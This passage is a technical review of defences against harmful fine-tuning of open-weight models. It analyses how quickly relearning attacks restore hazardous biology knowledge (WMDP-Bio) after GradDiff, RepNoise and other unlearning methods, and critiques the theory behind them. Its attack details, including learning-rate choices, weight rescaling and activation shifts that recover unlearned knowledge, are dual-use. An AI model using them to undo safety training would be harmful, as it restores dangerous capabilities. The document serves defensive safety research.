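The toxicity scores of 0.00 are also suspicious, because the original model scored 0.24 on the same prompts before any attack. In the sweep of learning rates on BeaverTails, every score of 0.00 came from a model that had stopped writing fluently. The toxicity test uses a different scorer, and the paper's table of toxicity scores doesn't mark which outputs were fluent, so the zeros could reflect either polite continuations or gibberish.

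### Relearning hazardous biology

A harmfulness score at the end of a fixed attack doesn't show how much longer the attacker had to train. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured this extra training directly for GradDiff and other defences. They used WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The defences had lowered the models' accuracy on these questions, and the attack was meant to restore it.

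The attacker trains on 1,020 of the questions, six at a time, for at most 510 steps (three epochs). The attack succeeds when accuracy on 255 held-out questions passes 60%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack with three random seeds at five learning rates. Training at rates below 10⁻⁶ never reached the threshold, and training at rates above 3 × 10⁻⁵ became unstable. They mostly used models that other researchers had published rather than reimplementing the defences. The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60%.

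| Defence | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not reached | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| *GradDiff's delay factor* | | *over 5* | *7.4* | *4.5* | *3.5* | *5.0* |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
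| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not reached | 126 |

The paper gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the caption but Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the appendix. The model with filtered training data is a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers kept hazardous biology out of its pre-training data. ELM is an unlearning method that trains a model to respond as if it knew nothing about the unwanted topic.

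Where the attack reached the threshold, it needed about 3.5 to 7 times as many steps against GradDiff as against an undefended model. The largest factor, 7.4, is the least reliable. It comes from an average of 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248 across three seeds, and the final accuracy averaged only 57.4%. Runs of 510, 80 and 80 steps would produce that average and spread, so probably one attack never passed 60% and the other two passed it quickly. Without the outlier, the factor would be below 3. The factor at the highest rate is also rough, because the undefended model passed at the first check, after ten steps, and may have reached the threshold sooner.

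The appendix contains another set of GradDiff runs, with less variation. These took 126, 73, 73 and 53 steps at the four higher rates, compared with 26, 26, 20 and 16 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This gives delay factors between about 3 and 5, which is probably a better estimate.

At the lowest rate, the model defended with GradDiff stayed below the 60% accuracy threshold for all 510 steps, but "not reached" overstates the defence's success. The model's accuracy still rose from 22.7% to 44.4%, close to the 48.2% that the undefended model scored before any training. To reach 60%, the attacker has to improve on the original model as well as undo the defence.

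### Different starting points

GradDiff began 37 percentage points below the threshold and the undefended model began 12 points below, so some of the delay could come from the longer distance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking all the copies, and comparing those that began with nearly the same accuracy. Rosati and colleagues did not adjust for starting accuracy. They acknowledge that it could in theory confound the comparison, but point out that attackers eventually reached the target with every earlier defence.

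ELM provides a rough control. Its starting accuracy was 20.4%, lower than GradDiff's, but it needed only 3 to 10 more steps than the undefended model at the four higher rates, so a low starting accuracy is not enough to slow an attack down. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the ascent term has pushed the loss. Two models can both get a question wrong, but one that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million has a much higher loss than one that is unsure.

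NPO, whose push against unwanted text fades as that text becomes unlikely, recovered faster than GradDiff at every rate where both passed the threshold, though by only four steps at the highest rate. This fits the idea that unbounded ascent gives some extra distance. RMU, representation rerouting and two variants of NPO, which are also unlearning methods, took 23 to 73 steps at the four higher rates. SpecDef, the paper's own method, instead rescales the weights so that fine-tuning broke the model within ten steps at every rate. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo the rescaling by adding layers.

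RepNoise did much better than the adversarial loss on BeaverTails, but here it recovered sooner than GradDiff. The tests differ in the kind of harm and in who trained the models, so neither establishes which method is better in general.

### What the delay costs the defender

GradDiff's slower recovery may come with a loss of usefulness. Some of the ready-made models in the relearning table come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. For that paper, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, including GradDiff, and tested each model's general abilities. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open-ended questions, the GradDiff model scored 0.13 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original. The TAR model scored 0.12, and the other six scored between 0.68 and 0.78. The GradDiff and TAR models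 often had difficulty producing fluent text.

These were also the two slowest unlearning methods to recover in the relearning table, excluding the filtered model. With so few methods this could be a coincidence, and the GradDiff model in the table may not be the one Che and colleagues trained. But the pattern matches the earliest demonstration of the adversarial loss, where the defence seemed to work because the attack broke the model. A developer who cares about the stability condition could not release a model that scores 0.13 on MT-Bench.

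The damage did not stop a determined attacker either. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack raised the GradDiff model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 25% to just 27%, but their best attack on its weights or activations raised it to 67%, close to the original model's 70%. A developer who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. These percentages are not comparable with those in the relearning study, which measured accuracy differently.

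### Steps as a measure of resistance

The filtered model's 126 steps at the highest learning rate are not directly comparable with the Llama rows, though they look better than any GradDiff result. The unfiltered version of the same model learns nothing useful at learning rates below 10⁻⁵, so this model family is slower to fine-tune even without filtering.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found a more basic problem with comparing step counts, which depend on how a model's weights are scaled as well as on what the model has learned. They multiplied one set of weights in each attention layer by a constant and divided a matching set by the same constant. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters how gradient descent moves the weights. In their attack, the unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy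 on the training questions in a median of 125 steps and the filtered model in 150. After rescaling, the filtered model also took 125. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction slowed it to 225. An attacker can change the scaling in one pass over the weights, without any training. They did not test GradDiff this way.

The attacker also chooses the learning rate, so the fastest successful attack matters more than the average one. In the relearning table, the fastest attack took 10 steps on the undefended model and 50 on the GradDiff model. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes, so the extra 40 are not a serious obstacle. The adversarial loss delays an attacker who uses a low learning rate and few examples, but the delay shrinks or disappears when the attacker increases either one.

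Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, old or new, was robust to 200 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The paper suggests saving the change in weights that the unlearning produced and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. A company that sells hosted fine-tuning could do this for every customer, but a developer that has published its weights could not do it for people who fine-tune their own copies.

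## Which layers the adversarial loss changes, and why

In the study that introduced RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the adversarial loss and examined its weights and activations. They concluded that the defence is weak because it is "superficial", acting mostly in the last layers and leaving earlier representations of harmful text largely intact.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

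Calling a defence's safety "superficial" can mean three different things: the defence's changes lie late in the network, near the output; the information behind harmful answers is still in the model; or a little fine-tuning reverses the defence.

These claims often go together, but none implies the others. For instance, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues slowed relearning just by rescaling a model's attention weights, which removed no information. For a developer, the main problem is quick reversal. Where the changes occur and what information remains matter because they might explain it.

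The similar term "shallow safety alignment" has an unrelated meaning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines it as safety training that changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. If the model gets past "I cannot", for example because an attacker has written the first words of a harmful answer for it, little stops it from continuing. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes this pattern as well known in current models.

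Here "shallow" refers to positions in the answer, not to layers in the network. A model could use all 32 of its layers to make "First" less likely and still predict the rest of the car-theft instructions as before. By contrast, the adversarial loss's ascent term covers every token of the harmful answer, but the changes it causes may be limited to a few layers.

### Weight distances

Rosati and colleagues first measured how far each layer's weights were from those of an undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat after the strongest BeaverTails attack. They used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, and measured it for the original model, the adversarial-loss model and the RepNoise model. For the adversarial-loss model, the largest distances were in the last layers, while the distances for RepNoise were more even across layers.

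Measuring distance from the attacked model makes the result harder to interpret. If the defence changed a layer by d and the attack changed it by a, the distance is the length of d − a, not the length of d. If both changes have length 1, the distance is 0 when they point the same way, about 1.4 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Opposed changes are plausible because the ascent term is the attacker's training step in reverse, and the defence and the attack used the same pairs. Some of the late-layer distance may therefore come from the attack. The original model's distances help because they give the length of a alone, but measuring each defended model against the original would have been more direct.

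How far the weights move is also a poor guide to how much the output changes. A small change to sensitive weights can alter the output a lot, while rescaling the attention weights moves them a long way without changing the output. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain what the weight changes mean.

### Layer read-outs

A layer read-out applies the language-model head and softmax to the representation after a given layer, which gives the probability the model would assign to each token if it stopped there. Rosati and colleagues did this at every layer for 100 harmful and 100 harmless BeaverTails samples and averaged the log-probabilities of the text.

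The table uses invented log-probabilities for "First" in the car example to show what differences such a test can detect. Both defended models have a loss of 12 on this token.

| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10.0 | −8.5 | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| Suppressed late | −10.0 | −8.5 | −6.2 | −12.0 |
| Suppressed throughout | −13.0 | −13.0 | −12.5 | −12.0 |

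In the adversarial-loss model, the probability of harmful text fell mostly towards the last layer, while in the RepNoise model it fell more evenly across layers.

This is the most direct evidence that the adversarial loss acts in the later layers, but a read-out detects only what the language-model head can decode. The head was trained on the last layer's representation, so earlier layers may hold the same information in a form it can't use. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer, whereas Rosati and colleagues describe applying the head directly. Early read-outs also tend to give the right token a low probability in any model, so a defence has less room to lower it.

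Averaging also hides differences between texts. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method, uses read-outs to estimate the earliest layer from which a token remains the top prediction through every later layer. This layer varies between inputs, so an average over 100 samples could combine answers that the defence suppresses in the middle of the network with others that it suppresses at the end.

Part of the contrast with RepNoise comes from how RepNoise is trained. It computes its ascent term by applying the language-model head at every layer, so training directly lowers the probabilities that the read-out measures. The comparison between the adversarial-loss model and the original doesn't have this problem.

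### Principal components of the last layer

Each last-layer representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, too many to plot directly. Rosati and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the representations vary most, then plotted 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples along them.

After training with the adversarial loss, the harmful samples still had distinct structure along both directions. After RepNoise, they clustered much more tightly, though one direction still separated them from the harmless samples. Rosati and colleagues plotted the adversarial-loss model after a successful attack, and its representations had largely returned to an arrangement like the original model's.

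The structure survived in the last layer, even though the other measurements found the largest changes there. But the plot covers only that layer, so it cannot show whether the defence acts in early or late layers. It also shows only two of the 4,096 possible directions, and information can sit in directions with little variance. Nor does spread measure information. If every distance between the points shrank to a tenth, the cloud would look collapsed, but a classifier with larger weights could separate the points just as well.

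### Linear probes

The probes test for information more directly. Rosati and colleagues gave each model 15,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe, and averaged each layer's activations over the text to get 4,096 numbers per layer. They then trained a linear classifier on 80% of the pairs to tell safe from unsafe. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. They tested it on the remaining 3,000 pairs and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

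In every model, the probes worked best in the middle layers and very poorly in the early ones. They detected harmfulness about as accurately in the adversarial-loss model as in the original. RepNoise reduced their accuracy by an amount that depended on its settings. Harmful fine-tuning of the original model didn't make the probes more accurate, which suggests that the attack used information the model already had.

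Rosati and colleagues note that probes can pick up spurious correlations. In BeaverTails, unsafe answers probably contain more words about weapons and drugs, and a probe could score well by detecting those words. The probes' poor results in the early layers are some evidence against this explanation, since averaged early activations roughly summarise which words appear in the text.

A bigger limitation is that the probe tests whether the model represents car-theft instructions as unsafe, not whether it could write them. A model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise them, and the adversarial loss rewards the model for treating harmful and harmless answers differently. A probe might therefore detect harmfulness easily even after a perfect defence of this kind. The probe result is good evidence that the adversarial loss does not erase the distinction between safe and unsafe text, but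 weak evidence that it preserves dangerous knowledge.

All four measurements come from one study of one 7-billion-parameter model, in which Rosati and colleagues used the adversarial loss as a baseline for their own defence, RepNoise. They also tested RepNoise on Llama-2-13b-Chat and four Qwen models, but did not report these measurements of the adversarial loss for those models. A different seed or β might change the pattern. The measurements are also only descriptive, because none of them involved restoring part of the adversarial-loss model to see whether harmful answers return.

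### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place is older than RepNoise. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the b's in strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

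Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper" around the old ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's original ability to count a's. Linear probes could still read the count of a's inside the fine-tuned model. Wrappers were often in the latter half of the network.

Probe accuracy fell noticeably only when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the pre-training learning rate, rather than a hundredth, and the old ability was a poor fit for the new task. They found a similar pattern in models that wrote simple children's stories. After they fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, probes could still detect information about twists.

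This supports the claim that old information remains, but it is weaker evidence about which layers change. The latter half of a network includes many more layers than the last few, and none of these experiments used an ascent term. The models were also tiny, and their tasks were artificial.

### A change spread across layers

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about location. They trained GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers, to prefer non-toxic continuations, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their analysis focused on the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Its output is a weighted sum:

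MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each value vector v is a fixed set of weights that makes certain tokens more likely. Each coefficient m depends on the input and sets how strongly its vector contributes. The toxic components that Lee and colleagues found intact after training are value vectors that make insults and swear words more likely. DPO hardly changed these or any other weights. Every parameter's cosine similarity with its original version stayed above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

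Many small changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations just enough to lower the toxic vectors' coefficients. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the weights that control when seven of the toxic vectors switch on by ten, and the score rose to 0.458. So this safety training was easy to undo even though it was spread across many layers.

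They suggest that the difference from Jain and colleagues' results may arise because DPO penalises drift from the original model's output probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which might allow large, local changes. They did not test this.

### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence to an intervention on the adversarial loss. It studies DPO and a version of gradient difference that combines an ascent term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on reference text. For each of two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OLMo-7B, the researchers chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter, and unlearned them using thousands of passages from the model's pre-training data or a replica of it. This makes the experiment more relevant to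 harmful abilities than one on facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning.

Hong and colleagues then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured how far the token scores returned to their original values:

knowledge recovery score = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

For example, if the mean squared error in the scores falls from 10 to 2, the recovery score is 0.8. Restoring the MLP value vectors gave a recovery score below 0.001 for any choice of layers. Restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more in both models. In a stricter version that held the other parts fixed, the coefficients still gave at least 0.8, compared with about 0.08 for attention on Llama and 0.2 on OLMo. The language-model head had hardly changed (cosine similarity above 0.999), so a "late"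 change here means one in the last transformer layers, not the head.

These results show where the effect of unlearning passes through the network, but not necessarily where training changed the weights. The coefficients in layer 31 depend on the outputs of all the earlier layers. If training shifts the activations slightly in each of 20 layers, the final coefficients will change, and restoring their original values will undo much of the effect. Hong and colleagues' results could be consistent with the spread-out changes in GPT-2. The results also suggest that drift penalties don't fully explain that spread, since both unlearning methods in the study limit drift from the original model.

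### Later studies of unlearning

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated *TOFU*, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, into four more languages. They then made Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B unlearn two of those authors, mainly using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. For each question, they compared the final token's representation before and after unlearning. In Qwen, the two representations stayed close through the early and middle layers and diverged in the later ones.

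Xiang and colleagues' own principal component analysis suggests that the change may begin earlier. For Chinese questions, the models before and after unlearning formed separate clusters by layer 10. For English questions, the clusters often overlapped, but the representations of individual questions had still shifted. Cosine similarity may miss such shifts because even unrelated questions score highly on it. The evidence for change in late layers is therefore suggestive, but it depends on the measure.

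They have stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. They unlearned a different group of authors, recorded how this shifted the activations, and subtracted that shift from the original unlearned model's activations as it answered. This brought back about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, with no further training. They tuned how much of the shift to subtract on the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures are upper estimates. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. Unlearning with gradient ascent and with NPO gave similar results.

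*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that knowledge remains, but explains differently how unlearning hides it. Across six unlearning methods and three models, unlearning seemed to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the prompt. Emphasising those keywords brought back much of the knowledge without changing the weights. This disruption could begin well before the last layers.

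These studies broadly support the claim that fine-tuning leaves old information in place. There is less support for the claim that fine-tuning acts mainly in the last layers, and that result seems to depend on the training method and the measurement.

### Does the loss require a late change?

Any explanation of why the later layers change starts from the definition of cross-entropy, which depends only on the final token scores. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can raise the loss either by lowering the correct token's score or by raising other tokens' scores. Neither requires the model to lose any knowledge.

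But this premise alone does not imply late change. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the head reads the total after the last layer. For one token, the ascent term pushes the final representation in the direction

(average of all tokens' head vectors, weighted by their probabilities) − (head vector of the correct token)

Any layer can contribute to this push by adding output that points away from the correct token's vector, and gradient descent updates all the layers. Changing the late layers can therefore satisfy the loss, but the loss alone doesn't explain why the change would happen there.

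The next premise is that changing late layers is enough to suppress the text. *GROM* (2026), an unlearning method, partly supports this. It edits a small band of late layers, after which the model no longer outputs memorised text and otherwise behaves much as before. However, GROM selects those layers using a read-out-based score that favours layers writing directly to the output.

Two other unlearning papers give evidence against targeting only the final layers. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that gradients are large in the final layers but that updating only the last two layers gives poor unlearning. *KUDA* (2026), which changes representations as well as outputs, finds that deeper layers are not necessarily better places to unlearn. These results needn't contradict *GROM*, because the adversarial loss only has to make an answer unlikely, which is easier than removing the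 knowledge behind it.

The last layers also have a plausible way to do this. Harmfulness was easiest to read with the probes in the middle of the network, and a late layer could use that signal to lower the scores of harmful continuations without changing the scores of refusals. The defence would then depend on the same information that a deeper defence tries to remove.

This premise is still an inference for the adversarial loss itself, because Rosati and colleagues ran layer-freezing experiments only on RepNoise. A simple test would be to freeze all but the last few layers, train on the adversarial loss, and see whether the harmful loss rises as much as usual.

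### Why early layers might resist change

The third premise is that the stability term discourages changes to early layers, because harmful and harmless text both rely on features computed there, such as grammar. Damage to an early layer also affects every later layer, while a change in the last layer affects only the final scores.

The gradients make this more precise. Let g_s be one layer's part of the gradient of the harmless loss, and g_a its part of the gradient of the harmful loss. To a first approximation, the ascent part of one training step changes the harmless loss by:

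η · β · (sum of g_s · g_a over all layers)

If the gradients of the harmful loss and the refusal loss point the same way in a layer, raising the harmful loss there also raises the refusal loss. If they are at right angles, a small step that raises the harmful loss leaves the refusal loss almost unchanged. The premise implies that the gradients are more closely aligned in early layers than in late ones.

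*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measures a related quantity, the cosine similarity between gradients on text to forget and text to retain. The paper links high similarity to collateral damage from unlearning. It finds lower similarity in "grokked" models, which were trained well past the point of fitting their data and came to generalise better. However, the paper compares stages of training, and a direct test of the premise would compare layers within an adversarial-loss model.

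There are reasons for doubt. The original model already refuses well, so the harmless loss and its gradient start small. The stability term therefore does little to resist changes at first and mainly repairs damage later. It also covers only refusals, not harmless text in general. If Lee and colleagues are right about drift penalties, a term that preserves existing behaviour could spread changes across the network instead of confining them to the last layers.

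*Stable Forgetting* (2025) suggests a different cause that doesn't involve the stability term. It proves that, in a simple feedforward network trained by gradient ascent, the token scores grow very large as the loss approaches its maximum. The resulting instability starts in the final layer and spreads to earlier ones. If this explains the pattern, gradient ascent alone should also change the layers near the output most, and a bounded loss should produce a weaker version of the same pattern. But Xiang and colleagues found divergence in the late layers after DPO, whose gradient shrinks as training succeeds, so runaway growth in the token scores can't be the only cause.

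### Low information at the output, high information inside

Rosati and colleagues complete the explanation with information theory. Let X be the input text, Z its representation and Y the next token. The mutual information between X and Z is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Because the model computes its output from Z, the output can't contain more information about X than Z does. This is the data processing inequality, and it works in only one direction. Removing all information about X from Z removes it from the output, but removing it from the output need not remove it from Z.

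Suppose X is one of four equally likely harmful texts, and each text has its own representation Z. Z then carries two bits of information about X. If the head assigns the same token probabilities to all four representations, the output carries no information about X, but Z still carries two bits.

The mathematics is sound, but applying it to the adversarial-loss model is an inference. The probes show that some information about the input remains, but a safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a proof that in networks with many more weights than they need, gradient ascent raises the loss while leaving internal representations largely intact. The proof is a general reason to expect the same of this defence, but it is not a measurement of it.

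Mutual information also does not measure whether gradient descent can find the information, which is what matters to an attacker. Encrypting a representation, for example, would preserve all of its information but make it very hard to use without the key.

One step in Rosati and colleagues' argument is weaker than they present it. They cite a theorem by Wang and colleagues (2021) that raising the prediction loss lowers I(Z; Y), the information Z carries about the correct next token. This isn't true in general. The loss L is always at least as large as H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that would remain if the model made the best possible use of Z. It follows that:

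I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

A low loss guarantees that Z is informative, but Z can also be informative when the loss is high. For example, a representation might always identify the correct token in a vocabulary of two equally common tokens, "First" and "Then". If the head gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61, as high as in the car example. Swapping the head's two rows would reduce the loss to 0.01 without changing the representation.

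## Why further fine-tuning brings harmful answers back

Information that survives inside a model helps an attacker only if gradient descent can recover it with little compute. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati and colleagues argue that a higher loss on harmful text makes recovery harder. They model an attack as a path from the released weights to weights that produce harmful answers, and estimate how likely training is to complete that path in a given time.

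### The argument for resistance

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto derived the formula behind this estimate in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018). They wanted to predict how easily a network trained for one task could learn another. Because each training step uses a small random batch, they model the weights as a particle that rolls downhill while being kicked in random directions. They then use physics to calculate the probability that the particle gets from one place to another in a fixed time.

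Rosati and colleagues use a simplified version. With θ₀ for the released weights, θ* for the harmful weights the attacker reaches at time t*, and L for the average loss on harmful pairs, it reads:

probability ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θₜ) dt) dθ

The first factor, the static potential, depends only on the harmful loss at the start and end of fine-tuning. The second, reachability, sums over the possible paths, giving less weight to those with large gradients. A defender controls only the starting point, θ₀, and wants one that makes the product of the two factors small.

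Their Theorem 1 states that the best starting weights are those that minimise I(X; Z), the information that the representation carries about the input text. The proof has four main steps:

1. Raising the prediction loss lowers I(Z; Y), the information about the correct next token.
2. Raising the loss also makes the gradients larger, which lowers reachability.
3. A higher starting loss increases the gap between the start and end of the journey.
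4. Minimising I(X; Z) also minimises I(Z; Y), by the data processing inequality. Rosati and colleagues assume that this raises the loss, which brings in steps 2 and 3.

Step 1 does not always hold, as the example with a two-token vocabulary showed. Steps 2 and 3 also have problems, partly because of the simplifications.

The original formula includes a noise constant, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and a term for the curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues drop the noise and set the curvature term to zero, though they acknowledge that curvature could matter a great deal. They argue that removing the noise only makes the attack look more likely, so the weights that minimise the simplified probability also minimise the true one. That does not follow, because the simplified probability is only an upper limit, and lowering it need not lower the true probability.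 The noise also matters in practice, because the attacker controls it by choosing the learning rate and batch size.

### The sign of the static potential

The static potential equals exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)), so it grows with the starting loss. In the car example, the attack lowers the loss on "First" from 4.61 to 0.51, which gives a factor of 60. If the defender first raises that loss to 13.8, the factor is 600,000. The factor can exceed one because only the whole product has to behave like a probability. As written, this half of the formula makes the attack more likely after the defence.

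Increasing the static potential raises the transition probability, because the static potential multiplies the rest of the formula. Rosati and colleagues note that ascent increases the static potential, but conclude that the transition probability falls. In the original formula, from Achille and colleagues, a larger drop in loss also makes the transition more likely. This removes one of the two reasons for expecting ascent to help the defender. It doesn't prove that ascent helps the attacker overall, because a higher starting loss may also mean a longer path, which would lower reachability.

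Experiments in the original paper suggest another reason to expect attacks to be easy. Achille and colleagues compared fine-tuning times between image-classification tasks and found that moving from a complex task to a related simple one was generally easier than the reverse. For example, going from 100 kinds of object to 10 was easier than going from handwritten digits to 100 kinds of object. A harmful fine-tuning attack is more like the first case, because the model has already learned from a vast body of text and the attacker wants a narrow part of what it learned. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used small image networks.

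### Whether steep gradients are an obstacle

Step 2 of the proof treats a large gradient as something that slows the attacker. In the original formula, a path becomes less likely when the weights' velocity v differs from the downhill gradient g. Leaving aside curvature and constants, the penalty at each moment is:

(v − g)² = v² + g² − 2vg

A path that moves downhill at exactly the speed set by the gradient has no penalty, however steep the slope. If the path's speed v and the gradient g are both 2, the penalty is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. If the ground is flat and v is still 2, the penalty is 4. A path to the attacker's goal is therefore easier down a steep slope than over level ground.

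The reachability factor appears to penalise steepness because it contains only v² and g². The cross term, −2vg, adds up along the path to the total drop in loss, so it appears in the static potential instead. *Representation Noising* counts g² as an obstacle but leaves out the offsetting benefit from the static potential.

The Llama model with every weight set to zero is a counterexample to the claim that large gradients are what protect a model. Its gradients are all zero, so nothing in the simplified formula lowers its reachability, yet gradient descent can never change its weights. It does fit the conclusion of Theorem 1, because its representations carry no information about the input.

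Measurements on real defended models are consistent with this. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues tracked gradients during relearning attacks and found that defended models often started with larger gradients than the undefended one. But when GradDiff, NPO or RepNoise resisted an attack, the gradients had become small and the loss had stopped changing.

Removing information from the representations may still be a good idea, but that is more a reason to use RepNoise's noise term than the ascent term, which doesn't necessarily remove any information.

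### The gradient on a suppressed token

The property of cross-entropy that makes ascent hard to stop in defence training also gives the attacker a strong gradient. If sᵢ is the score of token i, softmax gives it the probability:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The attacker minimises the loss on the harmful token, which has index y:

L = −ln p_y = −s_y + ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any score sᵢ is pᵢ. The first term contributes −1 for the harmful token and nothing for the others. The gradient on each score is therefore the token's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the harmful token and 0 for every other token:

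∂L/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − targetᵢ

For "First", this gives:

| Probability of "First" | Loss | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | −0.999999 |

The minus sign means that gradient descent raises the token's score. The gradient's size can never exceed one, and between the last two rows it grows by about 1% while the loss triples. Gradient ascent therefore moves the score further from the attacker's goal without weakening the gradient that fine-tuning uses to raise it again. That gradient is near its maximum size when the defence has worked best.

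### A toy attack

A toy example, invented for this report, shows how many steps the extra distance adds. A model chooses between a harmful token and a refusal token. The refusal token's score stays at zero, and the harmful token's score is s = w·h, where h is the activation from the layer below and w is a weight in the head. The attacker trains only w, with a step size η of 0.5.

The gradient on w is (p − 1)·h, so one step adds η·(1 − p)·h to w and η·(1 − p)·h² to the score. Treating the steps as a continuous movement gives the number needed to bring the harmful token from a starting score s₀ to a probability of 0.5, where the score is zero:

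steps ≈ (1 − s₀ − exp(s₀)) / (η·h²)

| Starting probability | Starting score | Steps with h = 1 | Steps with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 8 | 778 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 20 | 2,042 |

With h = 1, the attacker needs only 2.6 times as many steps when the harmful token is made 500 times less likely. Each further tenfold cut in the probability adds about 4.6 steps, regardless of earlier cuts, because the score falls with the logarithm of the probability.

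In this example, weakening the representation by reducing h protects the model much better than suppressing the output. With h at 0.1, every attack takes 100 times as many steps, because a small activation reduces both the gradient on w and the effect of w on the score.

But this protection only works if the attacker doesn't train the lower layer. If h is 0.1 and the harmful token still starts at a probability of 0.05, w has to be about −29. The gradient on h is proportional to w, so it is very large. An attacker who trains both layers moves h from 0.1 to about −14 in a single step, which reverses the sign of the score and makes the harmful token almost certain. In a real network, such a jump would probably damage other outputs, so an attacker would use a smaller step size. Even then, the large weight in the head lets the attacker quickly overcome the effect of the small activation.

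Attackers also normally use Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Under Adam, w moves by roughly the same amount per step whether h is 1 or 0.1, so the smaller activation needs about 10 times as many steps instead of 100 times as many. Raising the learning rate could make up the remaining factor of 10, if no other part of the network broke first.

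The toy example is much simpler than a real attack, which trains on thousands of tokens at once and changes weights that many of them share, so one update can help or hurt many predictions. The example also has no harmless answers for the attacker to preserve, and its step counts depend on an arbitrary step size. Its factor of 2.6 therefore does not predict the delay in real models, where the measured delays from GradDiff were mostly factors of about 3 to 5. The example shows only that strong suppression at the output can produce a short delay.

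### Large activations and fast recovery

h plays the same role in real networks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of each weight in a linear layer includes its input activation as a factor. Fine-tuning can therefore move only the weights whose inputs are activated by its data. A change to weights that respond only to forgotten text could survive fine-tuning on other text. It is less likely to survive an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful examples, because those examples activate the same inputs again.

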